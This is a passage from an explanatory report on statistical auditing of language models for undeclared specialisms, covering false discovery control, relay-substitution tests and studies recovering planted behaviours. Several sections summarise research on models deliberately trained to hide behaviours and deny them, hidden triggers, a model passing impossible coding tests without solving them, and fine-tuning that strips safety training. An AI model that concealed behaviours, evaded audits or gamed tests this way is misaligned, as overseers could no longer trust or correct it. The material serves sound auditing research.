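The formula assumes that an ordinary suspect is exchangeable with the references, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities. Niu and colleagues also show that if the real probabilities differ from those under exact exchangeability by at most *δ* for any event, the bound on the false alarm rate rises by at most *δ*. A test at 5% with a *δ* of 0.10 could thus raise false alarms up to 15% of the time. A small customer-service model compared with a panel of large general assistants might easily be that far from exchangeable.

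### A milder correction

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. An auditor who plans to follow up every flag may not need that, and can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and comparing the one at rank *r* with *r* × *q* / *m*, where *q* is the acceptable share. The auditor finds the last p-value below its limit, then flags that domain and every domain before it in the order.

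In this invented example, the auditor tests ten domains with *q* at 5%. The five domains not shown have larger p-values.

| Rank | Domain | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemistry | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Nutrition | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Medicine | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Tax law | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Geology | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

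Bonferroni flags only chemistry, while Benjamini–Hochberg also flags nutrition and medicine. It flags medicine only because chemistry and nutrition have even smaller p-values. As *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* points out, both methods apply the same limit to the smallest p-value, so if medicine had been the model's only striking domain, its p-value of 0.013 would have failed under both.

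This also lets the auditor cheat, perhaps by accident. If a developer advertises its model as a coding assistant, adding programming to the list of domains would add a near-certain flag and loosen the limits for all the others. The list should therefore exclude domains the developer has declared.

The original procedure is valid for independent or positively correlated p-values, and a stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers other kinds of dependence. Niu and colleagues prove that the original procedure also works when all the p-values come from one shared set of references, provided that exchangeability holds and the auditor uses their rank formula. Their proof doesn't cover p-values from a t-distribution. This limit matters for a hosting platform that compares 1,000 models with one small panel, because a panel with an unusually narrow spread will inflate all 1,000 z-scores together.

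*Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* recommends controlling the false discovery rate when the aim is to pick candidates from a large set for stricter testing later. A search for undeclared knowledge has much the same aim.

### When specialised models are rare

If the platform tests 1,000 models in one domain and 20 of them have an undeclared specialism there, a test with 80% power will correctly flag 16 of those 20. If the test also flags 5% of the 980 ordinary models, it will produce 49 false flags, so only about a quarter of all its flags will be correct.

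Teachers who use software to detect AI-written essays have the same problem. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives an example in which people wrote 9,900 of 10,000 essays. A detector with a 5% false positive rate wrongly flags about 495 of the human-written essays, and only about 16% of its flags are right. The same detector is right 95% of the time when AI-written essays are common.

In both cases the error is to read a small p-value as a small chance of being wrong. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) argues that, across science, the chance that a positive finding is true depends on the study's power and bias, and on how many of the relationships tested are real. That chance falls when researchers test more relationships with less reason to expect each one. If the platform tested ten domains per model, and each of the 20 specialised models was unusual in just one,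 there would be 16 correct flags and about 499 false ones.

Nobody knows how many models have undeclared specialisms, so all these shares are guesses. An auditor can still say whether the evidence should raise or lower the guess. The retailer's employee had already seen detailed, correct answers about medicines, which raises it. If 30% of models that prompt such a comment are specialised, about 87% of the models flagged by the same test would be specialised. A flag from screening a thousand models therefore deserves much less trust than the same z-score in a case like this.

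Raising the threshold removes a larger share of false flags than of correct ones, but it removes many of both. The next table uses the same 1,000 models and assumes that both groups' z-scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| False alarm rate | z-score needed | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 11 | 10 | 53% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5 | 1 | 85% |

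At the strictest setting, most flags are right, but the platform misses 15 of the 20 specialised models. A weak test misses even more. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar tested whether changes to a prompt altered the answers of eight models. With a 20% false positive rate, they detected between 15% and 43% of the real changes, depending on the model. With a 1% rate, they detected at most 5%. When a test detects so few changes, improving the questions makes more sense than adjusting the threshold.

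### KBF: a test with a known reference

The most thoroughly tested threshold for knowledge questions comes from a related problem, checking whether a relay serves the model it advertises. Relays are companies that resell access to other developers' models, and they can save money by secretly passing requests to a cheaper model. In the *KBF* method, an auditor asks the relay factual questions and compares the answers with those of the advertised model from its official source.

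The choice of questions is the clever part. Most models know common facts, so these questions don't distinguish between them. For very obscure facts, a model may guess differently each time. Between the two is what the researchers call the knowledge boundary, where a model keeps giving the same answer but other models often give a different one. They measured this with four models, taking each in turn as the reference:

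| Type of question | Reference repeats its own answer | Other models give that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | Nearly always | 78% to 96% |
| Near the boundary | 84% to 93% | 44% to 79% |
| Beyond the boundary | 39% to 45% | Less often, but hard to tell from the reference's own inconsistency |

To find boundary questions, the auditor has the official model propose obscure numerical facts, such as boiling points, drug half-lives and chromosome counts. For example, GPT-5.4 reliably gives the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane as 126°C. The auditor asks the model each question once at temperature 0 and twice at 0.7, and keeps the question only if all three answers agree. A second filter usually drops questions on which a small, cheap model gives the same answer. The answer doesn't have to be correct, because a mistake that a model repeats identifies it just as well.

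Next, the auditor measures how often the official model disagrees with its own stored answers. GPT-5.4 disagreed on 1.6% of 317 questions, or about five. That count could be low by chance, so the auditor uses the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true rate still reasonably compatible with the result. At 99% confidence, five mismatches in 317 give a bound of about 4.1%.

The relay then gets the same questions. If *k* of its *n* usable answers don't match, the auditor calculates

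*p* = Pr(*X* ≥ *k*), where *X* ~ Binomial(*n*, *p*₀)

and *p*₀ is the bound. This is the chance of at least *k* mismatches if the relay's true mismatch rate were as high as the bound. Below 0.05, the auditor concludes that the relay's model is different. With 317 usable answers and a bound of 4.1%, that takes 20 mismatches, or 6.3%.

The researchers tried this method on 16 commercial models. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price tier, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of a model against itself. In September 2026, they wrote new questions for 28 models, including 13 newer ones, and again had no false alarms. Sixteen tests are limited evidence of a low false alarm rate, since a method with a 17% rate would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. With all 44 tests, that figure falls from 17% to about 7%, if we treat the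 tests as independent.

Another test replaced the statistical bound with a fixed margin above the official model's own mismatch rate. A margin of 1 percentage point caught every substitution but raised two false alarms in 16. Margins of 4 to 6 points also caught every substitution, with no false alarms, and at 10 points the detection rate fell to 93.5%. A range of margins worked well because the mismatch rates of the official and substituted models were far apart.

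The method flagged 72 of 85 upgrades, in which the relay served a more expensive model than it advertised. All 13 misses involved reference models with at most 115 questions and an upper bound of at least 10.7%, so the test allowed more mismatches before raising a flag. A stronger model can also reproduce many of a weaker model's correct answers. Relays that replace only some requests are harder to catch too. In simulations that reused stored answers, two rounds of questions reached 95% detection only when the substitute handled at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models.

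An auditor of domain knowledge can borrow several parts of this procedure. Questions near the boundary are the most informative, and an upper bound is safer than a point estimate. The auditor should also measure a model's inconsistency before interpreting a difference, and compare models under the same conditions. When the researchers varied the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the temperature and the use of retrieved documents, KBF raised no false alarms in 30 tests. A rival method called MET raised 29 in 30, compared with one in 16 under standard conditions. A retailer's chatbot runs behind a long customer-service prompt, so the panel models should answer the probe pairs behind the same prompt.

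The threshold itself doesn't carry over from relays to ordinary models. An honest relay should behave exactly like the official model, apart from noise, so asking more questions makes even a small departure visible. An ordinary model has no reference model that it should match. It differs from the panel's average for many reasons, and asking more questions won't remove those differences. A mismatch also doesn't show which model knows more, since it may come from a shared error that the relay's model doesn't make.

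Borrowing KBF's second filter would be dangerous, because keeping only the medical questions that the suspect answers correctly and a cheap model gets wrong would itself give the suspect a large pair gap. KBF can select questions this way because its false alarm rate depends on a fresh test of the official model on those same questions.

Even with such low error rates, the researchers treat a flag as a reason to investigate. They recommend repeating the test with new, private questions before drawing conclusions about a provider. Their audit of real relays flagged 7 of 28 services.

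### Tests that run while data arrive

An auditor may want to check the results after every hundred questions and stop as soon as the suspect looks unusual. With an ordinary test, this is another form of multiple testing. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied companies that use one language model to grade another's answers and watch for changes in the grades. A common practice is to run a z-test at the 5% level each time a new grade arrives. On data streams where nothing had changed, this raised a false alarm 75% of the time.

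Behavioural shift auditing offers a way to keep looking without this penalty. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test whether a model still behaves like an earlier version of itself. Their method treats evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler:

1. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money.
2. Both versions answer a new prompt, and a scoring program rates each answer, for example for toxicity.
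3. The gambler bets on how the two scores will differ, using a small neural network trained only on earlier prompts.
4. The auditor declares a change if the gambler's money ever reaches 1/*α*, which is 20 units for an error rate *α* of 5%.

If nothing has changed, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 5%, however often the auditor checks. In a simpler game, a gambler who stakes a fifth of their money on each toss of a fair coin needs 17 straight wins to reach 20 units. If the gambler wins 70% of tosses instead, it takes about 50 tosses at the average growth rate.

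Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and compared the fine-tuned versions with the originals. Even for the versions closest to the original Llama 3 model, the test detected nearly 80% of the changes within 2,000 prompts. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. When they compared two models' translations, about 100 prompts were enough in nearly every run.

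Tiny changes in behaviour are often harmless, so the test ignores changes smaller than a tolerance, *ε*. In the translation test, the researchers set *ε* to the difference that adding a few worked examples to the prompt would make. Choosing *ε* sets a threshold for the size of a change, not its statistical significance.

For domain knowledge, this kind of test is suited to checking a vendor's updates. The auditor could give the old and new versions the same medical pairs and stop early if the answers clearly differ. The test can't show that either version is unusual compared with other models. The researchers also warn that it isn't designed for highly isolated changes. A general medical test might miss an improvement limited to lithium interactions.

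If a language model grades the answers, a change in the grader can look like a change in the model being tested. To detect this, Li has the grader regrade a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Those answers never change, so if their grades change, the grader has changed. In all 60 runs with a real update to the grading model, this method correctly attributed the change to the grader.

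### Leaving room for "unresolved"

With a single threshold, even borderline cases get a definite verdict. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, built a tool with a middle category because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed detection. The tool samples a model's weights and estimates the probability that the model was built from a particular older one. It reports a match only at 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it labels the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

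Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose developers had documented their parentage, and on 107 pairs of unrelated models. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66, so there were no false accusations. They describe the middle band as empty in this test, but the pair at 0.66 falls inside it. A simple cut-off at 0.50 would have led to a false accusation against that pair's developer. The probabilities come from a formula fitted to artificial models, and Bin Adil and Aamir advise trusting the categories more than the exact numbers.

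The tool treats missing evidence similarly. If it can't compute a measurement, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so a gap in the data never counts towards a match. It also reports an inconsistency only when the weights contradict a developer's explicit claim about a model's parentage, because failing to mention a parent isn't a false statement.

An auditor of undeclared capabilities can't adopt that last rule, because the search is for what documents leave out. But the distinction should affect the wording. Unless the model card makes an explicit claim about the model's ability, a flag supports at most the conclusion that the model appears unusually strong in a domain its public documentation omits.

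### Screening, then confirming

A second test with new questions is the obvious way to thin out false flags. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out how much replication helps. For a result that passes two independent tests out of two, the chance that it is true is

*R*(1 − *β*)² / (*R*(1 − *β*)² + *α*²)

where *R* is the prior odds, 1 − *β* is the power and *α* is the false alarm rate. With the platform's 20 specialised models in 1,000, about 13 specialised models and 2 or 3 ordinary ones would pass both tests. The share of correct flags would rise from 25% to 84%. If each test had only 20% power, it would reach just 25%, which is why Moonesinghe and colleagues warn against underpowered replications.

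Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) applied a similar check to language models in *Measurement Under Selection*. They searched one part of the data for types of question on which a model made more mistakes, then reported a pattern only if it had the same direction in the other part and made a difference of at least 10 percentage points. To count false reports, they shuffled the model's errors so that no real pattern remained. A Benjamini–Hochberg screen alone found a false pattern in about 5% to 7% of trials, and adding the second check reduced this to about 1.5%.

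This reduced statistical power. In simulations with 115 to 160 questions and the paper's own screening rule, a real difference of 15 points was confirmed less than 10% of the time. Detecting 80% of real patterns required a difference of at least 36 points.

Domain probing benefits less from a second test than these figures suggest. Every pattern in the shuffled data was due to luck, so it tended to vanish in new data. An ordinary model's pair gap is only partly luck, because a model that naturally leans a little towards medicine will still do so on new questions. In the eight-model example, the panel's spread of 4 points would still have been about 3.4 with unlimited questions. On those figures, and assuming bell curves throughout, about 20 of the platform's 49 false flags would survive a second test at the same threshold, rather than 2 or 3. About 14 of the correct flags would also survive,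 so only around 40% of the remaining flags would be right.

The second threshold therefore has to be strict enough on its own. It should also allow for every domain in the original search, even if only one or two reach the second stage, because the first stage will have picked out the domains in which the model is naturally lopsided. A workable rule, which combines these methods and has not itself been through a published trial, might look like this:

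1. Before testing, write down the domains, the panel, the scoring rule and both thresholds.
2. Screen every undeclared domain with a lenient rule, such as Benjamini–Hochberg with *q* at 10% or, for a single domain, a p-value below 0.05.
3. For each flag, have a specialist write new questions, with new controls from different subjects. Fix their wording and the prompt before any model sees them.
4. Give the new pairs to the suspect and to a larger panel.
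5. Confirm the flag only if the p-value passes a Bonferroni limit for all the original domains and the gap exceeds the panel's mean by a minimum number of points.
6. Call any flag that fails step 5 unresolved, and report it along with the confirmed ones.

New controls help because a model's lopsided scores may come from a weakness in the original control domains, such as gardening or sport. The minimum gap keeps the auditor from reporting a difference too small to matter. It should be smaller than the gap used in the screen, because luck tends to have raised the model's scores in the domains that pass, and their gaps will usually shrink on retesting.

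The screen mainly saves work, because the auditor has to write several hundred new pairs and test 20 models on them for only one or two domains instead of ten. With eight panel models and ten domains, the retailer's suspect had a z-score of 3, which gave a corrected p-value of 0.13. If it scored 3 again on new questions against a panel of 20, the p-value would be 0.0043, or 0.043 after correcting for ten domains, and the auditor could confirm the flag.

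If the second test fails, the auditor shouldn't write a third set of questions in the hope of a better result. Moonesinghe and colleagues note that Ioannidis had shown that when only one success is needed, each further attempt makes that success less convincing. If a false flag is due to chance alone, ten attempts at the 5% level would appear to confirm it at least once about 40% of the time.

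## How well do tests recover a domain that is known to be there?

When a test flags a real model, the auditor seldom finds out whether the flag was right, because only the developer knows what went into the training. Researchers therefore create models with a known specialism, usually by fine-tuning an open model on a chosen subject, and check whether a test can find it. In most of these experiments, researchers look for traces of the training in the model's everyday writing or internal activations instead of using probe pairs, so the results are better evidence about training history than about what the model knows.

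### Recognising a domain from everyday answers

Rane ran the experiment closest to an outside auditor's position. Rane fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model with 0.8 billion parameters, twice on each of 18 public datasets, producing 36 specialised versions. The datasets covered five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. Nearly every version trained on 1.5 million tokens (words or parts of words), so that larger datasets wouldn't change the model more.

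Each version then answered the same 200 prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine." The prompts avoid medical terms, code, numbers, foreign words and storytelling, so any sign of a domain must come from the model. Unlike probe pairs, these prompts require no specialist knowledge. A program summarised each version's answers by their length, most common tokens and average meaning, and a simple classifier predicted the domain from this summary.

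For each guess, the classifier learned only from versions trained on the other 17 datasets. To recognise a version trained on medical licensing questions, for example, it had to generalise from versions trained on other medical data, such as patients' exchanges with doctors. Rane repeated the test with the versions' weights and with their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

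| Evidence | Correct domain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, with token probabilities | 64% | 42% to 86% |
| Activations | 61% | 42% to 81% |
| Weights | 42% | 19% to 64% |

Before any training, Rane predicted that the weights would reveal most and the answers least. In the results, the answers revealed most and the weights least, but the intervals are too wide to establish the order, and the figure for weights is compatible with guessing. Leaving out the token probabilities changed one guess in 36 and left the accuracy at 64%, so an auditor who can read only a model's text would do almost as well as one who can also see the probabilities.

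The intervals are wide because two versions from the same dataset tend to succeed or fail together. Rane therefore calculated them by resampling whole datasets, which made them about as wide as an ordinary formula would give for 18 independent trials, not 36. Adding a third version per dataset left the accuracy at 63% and the interval at 41% to 83%. Adding new datasets would narrow the interval much more than adding new versions of the old ones.

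Testing on unseen datasets also prevents a classifier from scoring well just by recognising the dataset. In a pilot, the classifier had already seen another version fine-tuned on the same dataset, and it was right every time. A check with shuffled labels showed that it was recognising the dataset and had not necessarily learned anything about the domain. In *Delta Activations*, Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) made 15 fine-tuned versions of each of several models, three each for law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and code. They measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each version's activations on generic prompts, and the shifts formed clean groups by domain. But the three versions in each domain were trained on separate parts of a single dataset, so the groups may reflect datasets as much as domains.

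The two studies also got different results from written answers. In *Delta Activations*, grouping the versions by the meaning of their answers worked poorly, while Rane's classifier reached 61% from average meaning alone. Rane's explanation is that domain is not the main difference between the answers, so grouping them without labels misses the domain, while a classifier trained on labelled examples can detect it. The auditor needs only answers from the suspect model, but training the classifier takes labelled examples, which in Rane's study were all fine-tuned versions of the same base model. The auditor can't make these versions if the vendor hasn't named the base model or hasn't released its weights. Rane did not test whether a classifier built on one base model works on another.

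The two kinds of evidence led to different errors. Using the written answers, the classifier identified six of the eight medical versions and five of the eight creative ones, and four of its 13 errors were confusions between code and mathematics. The activation probe did well on code and non-English text, but it labelled four medical versions creative and three creative versions medical, perhaps because both kinds of training data are English prose. At most four of its "medical" labels were right, and at least three were wrong. These domains are very different from one another, so telling cardiology from pharmacology would presumably be harder.

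The most important limit for an auditor is that every version had been trained on one of the five domains. The test included no untuned model, and the classifier had no "none of these" answer. Given the retailer's customer-service model, it would have to pick one of the five, such as medical or creative, however ordinary the model was. The 64% therefore measures how well the method tells specialisms apart when a model is known to have one, and it gives no false alarm rate. Measuring that rate would require adding untuned models and models tuned on ordinary conversation, then counting how many the classifier labels medical. This should be affordable, since the original study kept to a $30 computing budget.

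### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An auditor who has the weights of both the suspect model and the model it came from can compare them to see what fine-tuning changed. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used this comparison in *WARP* to estimate how much of each kind of text a model had trained on. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, two small and fairly old models, on mixtures with known proportions. To imitate the missing stages of training, they blended the original and final weights in 15 ratios. At each stage, they measured whether a sample of each kind of text would have moved the weights in the same direction as the fine-tuning did.

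For BERT, the estimated shares were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. For GPT-2, the error was 10.4 points, a much smaller improvement. The domains were categories within a single dataset, such as news topics or review star ratings. The method also needs labelled samples from the source of the developer's data, which an outside auditor will rarely have.

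Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, worked with larger models, of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and didn't need the training data. They fed random web text to a model and its fine-tuned version and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. This difference reflected the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, translating the difference into words gave "culinary". When the researchers added an amplified version of the difference to a model fine-tuned to love cats as it was writing, the model put cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

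To measure how informative these traces are, the researchers gave them to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also question both versions of the model up to five times. A separate model graded the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. Across 33 planted models, the agent identified the broad aim (a grade of at least 2) in 91% of cases. The best agent without the traces did so in 39%, although it could ask 50 questions. The agent with the traces earned a grade of 4 or more, which required details, in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the best agent without them. A grade of 2 was easy to reach. For six models trained on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, the agent only had to name the subject or notice that the advice was bad.

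The trace seems to be a side effect of repetition. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions through a constant bias toward baking, even when the text is about something else. When the researchers added one sample of ordinary web text for every ten training examples, the trace shrank considerably. When they mixed the two in equal amounts, no agent's average grade rose above 2. The models still learned the false facts to some degree, though one of the three learned them noticeably less well. A developer who mixes general text into medical fine-tuning, perhaps only to preserve the model's other abilities, could remove most of the trace without meaning to.

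### Looking for text that only the suspect expects

Perplexity differencing needs less access. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a piece of text, and it is low when the model would have predicted the words itself. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give the suspect about 10,000 openings of three tokens each from general text, and let it continue each one for up to 100 tokens.
2. Calculate the perplexity of every continuation for the suspect and for a reference model.
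3. Sort the continuations by the difference and read the ones that the suspect finds natural and the reference finds surprising.

Its developers tried this on 76 models with planted behaviours, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For the vast majority, some of the top 100 continuations revealed the planted behaviour. An earlier version of the suspect model is the best reference, but a model from an unrelated family exposed the behaviours nearly as often, which helps when a vendor won't name its base model. The auditor needs to see the suspect model's token probabilities and choose how its answers begin, and many commercial services don't allow both.

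The method finds whatever is most distinctive about a model, which may not be what the auditor is looking for. In one of its failures, the top continuations revealed a decoy habit, the overuse of double negatives, instead of the target behaviour. For a customer-service model with medical knowledge, the top continuations might similarly be apologies about late parcels. The auditor could start from medical openings instead, but then the suspect and reference models would both write about medicine, so only the difference in perplexity would be informative.

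The method's developers also applied it to a model that nobody had tampered with, comparing an ordinary chat version of Qwen3-4B with its base model. Many of the top continuations were about Chinese law and politics. Other Qwen models didn't show this pattern.

What a model writes unprompted can reflect its pretraining as well as its fine-tuning. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), models each wrote 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, and the texts were sorted by domain. Among models whose pretraining data had a publicly known composition, the proportion of web-like text a model wrote correlated at 0.92 with the proportion in its data. Because these were real models, the result is in some ways more relevant than one from a model with a deliberately planted specialism. But web text is a very broad category, and this correlation doesn't show that the method would detect that a model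 had been trained on twice as much medical text as other models.

### Teaching another model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, also use a reference model, but they first train it to resemble the suspect. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns how the suspect normally behaves but gets no practice at anything those prompts don't touch. The researchers then give both models 518 groups of ten new prompts and see where the imitation fails. Each group receives a score:

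*z* = (*d* − *m*) / *s*

where *d* is the average distance between the two models' activations on the group's prompts, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of that distance on ordinary prompts.

This z-score compares a topic with other topics tested on the same model, whereas the z-score for a pair gap compares a model with other models.

The researchers tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had a hidden response to some trigger, and prompts that set it off had z-scores from 7 to 205. Neighbouring topics often stood out as well. One model quotes Voldemort when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. For that model, the group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could therefore get close to it. The researchers mark the top 5% of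 the 518 groups as notable, which is about 26 groups in any model, including one with no hidden response. If the scores were normally distributed, a Bonferroni threshold would be about 3.7, which would keep the ordinary Harry Potter group and drop the one about other fictional worlds.

A badly chosen set of prompts could produce high scores, for instance if some groups were strange. To guard against this, the researchers used the same 518 groups for every suspect. If the Harry Potter prompts were themselves odd, they should stand out in the other suspects too. A reference panel provides the same check for probe pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing that any hidden behaviour existed, although the researchers requested a few groups close to the triggers.

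None of the 12 suspects had a planted domain of knowledge, and the method might be poor at finding one. It relies on the ordinary prompts not covering what the auditor is looking for. People often ask chatbots about their health, so the imitation would probably learn how the suspect answers medical questions, and the difference between the two models would vanish. The auditor could remove medical prompts from the imitation's training, but then medicine might stand out in every suspect because the imitation wasn't trained on it, and the scores would mean little without a comparison between suspects. The method also requires the suspect's activations and a new fine-tuning run for each audit.

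### Leaving the search to an agent

All these methods still require someone to draw a conclusion from the evidence. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI agent does this. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. All then had further training, in a milder or stronger form, to stop them admitting to it.

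An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. The table lists some of the 13 set-ups.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
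| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper made most of the difference. Without it, the three best tools did no better than chat, partly because the agent didn't use them well. The agent never tried raw text in two thirds of the investigations that offered it. The three tools don't need access to activations, but they do need control over the format of the model's input, which a consumer chatbot doesn't give. Perplexity differencing later did even better on the same models, with an average success rate of 73%.

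Tools that read activations were less useful than the best prompting tools. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. With the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than about two percentage points. An auditing method that works on one model may therefore fail on another that was trained differently to have the same behaviour.

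The agent sometimes failed to use evidence that pointed to the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. A tool that labels patterns in a model's activations reported features related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. In another case, altering a model's activations produced confessions to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

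A fixed set of probe pairs avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to decide what to ask next or interpret a vague clue. An agent is more useful earlier, when the auditor doesn't know which domains to test. But the scoring in *AuditBench* would be too generous for that purpose. An agent that listed the ten most likely specialisms for any model would almost certainly include medicine, law and programming, and would often be right by luck. The agent also worked from the correct assumption that every model had something hidden, so the success rates, like Rane's, don't measure how often it would wrongly report something hidden in an ordinary model.

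### Specialised style without better answers

All these searches assume that training has a detectable effect on the model. A pair gap also assumes that the training improved the model's answers. Keng and Sun's comparison of two Llama 3.1 models shows that training may not do this. The medically tuned UltraMedical was no better than the general version at defining medical terms and was worse at recognising jargon.

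Rewording the questions didn't reverse the models' ranking. On definitions, though, the general model's lead shrank from 2 points to 0.3 when the prompt no longer told the models to act as clinical assistants, so it is safer to call them equal on that task. UltraMedical was also more confident. When only one model was wrong about jargon, the margin between "yes" and "no" was on average about twice as large for UltraMedical's errors as for the general model's.

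Keng and Sun then measured how much each internal component contributed to the answers. Largely the same components mattered in both models, but UltraMedical gave more weight to those that favoured calling a word jargon. When they recalculated the weighting, UltraMedical's accuracy at recognising jargon rose by 3 points but stayed below the general model's. This suggests that the medical training mostly changed how the model used what it already knew.

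The comparison is limited because the two models differ in more than exposure to medical text. The researchers tried to train a controlled pair, but the results weren't good enough to use. UltraMedical may also be better at medical tasks other than jargon. But an auditor who gave it probe pairs about terminology would probably find an ordinary pair gap, even though its name and training are openly medical.

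Prompting can separate style from knowledge even more cleanly, because an instruction changes what a model writes without changing its weights. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* instructed three models to concentrate on one of six subjects, such as numbers or social life, and had them continue neutral stories. The models used 1.9 to 3.7 more words per hundred from the chosen subject, not counting words from the instruction. The effect on exam questions was much weaker. Two models tended to do better on the chosen subject, the third did not, and the overall result could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.11).

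The same researchers also fine-tuned three base models on each subject. For every subject and base model, the version trained on that subject improved most at predicting new text about it. Better prediction of specialist text therefore seems a very reliable sign of specialist training, at least when the auditor can compare the model with its original.

Tests of a model's style and tests of its answers sometimes disagree. If a model has a large medical pair gap but writes like any other, it could have an undeclared capability, which may come from pretraining or from fine-tuning with plenty of general text mixed in. If it drifts into medical language but has an ordinary pair gap, it doesn't have such a capability, but the vendor's account of the training data may be incomplete, or there may just be a system prompt about health.

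### How closely planted specialisms resemble real ones

Real specialisms are probably fainter than most planted ones. Minder and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had adapted for practical work with biomedical, food and satellite images. The training examples were much more varied than those used for the planted models, and the trace in the activations almost disappeared. An agent that saw only the traces still described the training better than one that could ask 50 questions but saw no traces. When the first agent could also ask five questions, they distracted it and it lost that advantage. The agent couldn't send the models any images, which may explain some of the difficulty. Ordinary chat training, which is broader still, left little or no readable trace.

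Activation matching also did worst on two models that their developers had released in the normal way, which Haselhorst and colleagues tested for censorship of Chinese politics. The sensitive topics scored 5.0 for Qwen2.5 and 0.9 for a DeepSeek model, compared with at least 7 for each of the eight models with a hidden trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour arose less deliberately.

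Planted models are harder to probe in another respect. *AuditBench* trained its models specifically to deny what they were doing. A shop's chatbot with incidental knowledge of pharmacology usually has no such training, and its answers will show that knowledge if someone asks the right question. (A model that hides an ability until it sees a trigger is a different problem.) Low success rates for agents auditing secretive models therefore don't imply that probe pairs would miss an ordinary omission.

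Many real specialisms also begin in pretraining, as the chess skill of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct may have. Such a model has no earlier version to compare it with, which rules out most of the methods that look for changes in weights or activations. Probe pairs don't need an earlier version, but their detection rate for a planted domain has yet to be measured.

A suitable experiment would fine-tune many base models twice each, once on medical text mixed with general text and once on ordinary conversation alone. The researchers would vary the share of medical text and use separate questions to confirm that the medical versions had gained knowledge. They would then give probe pairs to every version and to a reference panel, without telling the scorers which model gave each answer. They would use the medical versions to measure the detection rate at each share of medical text, and the conversational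 versions to measure the false alarm rate. If the test flagged none of 60 conversational versions, the false alarm rate would probably be below 5%, assuming 60 independent trials. Ten versions of each of six base models would amount to far fewer independent trials than that.

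## When does a flag reflect wording and not knowledge?

The suspect in the eight-model example had a pair gap of +2, 12 points above the panel's mean of −10, but all its answers came from a single version of the questions. Suppose the auditor rewords the questions and instructions twice, without changing what they ask, and the suspect's gap is −5 and then −6. Its average over the three wordings is −3. If the panel's mean and its standard deviation of 4 stay the same, the suspect's z-score falls from 3 to 1.75. After the correction for a small panel, about 7% of ordinary models would have a gap that large, so the auditor would no longer flag the model.

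Rewording changes a pair gap when it helps or harms one half of the pairs more than the other. It changes the z-score when the gap shifts by a different amount for the suspect than for the panel.

### Finding the answer in the text

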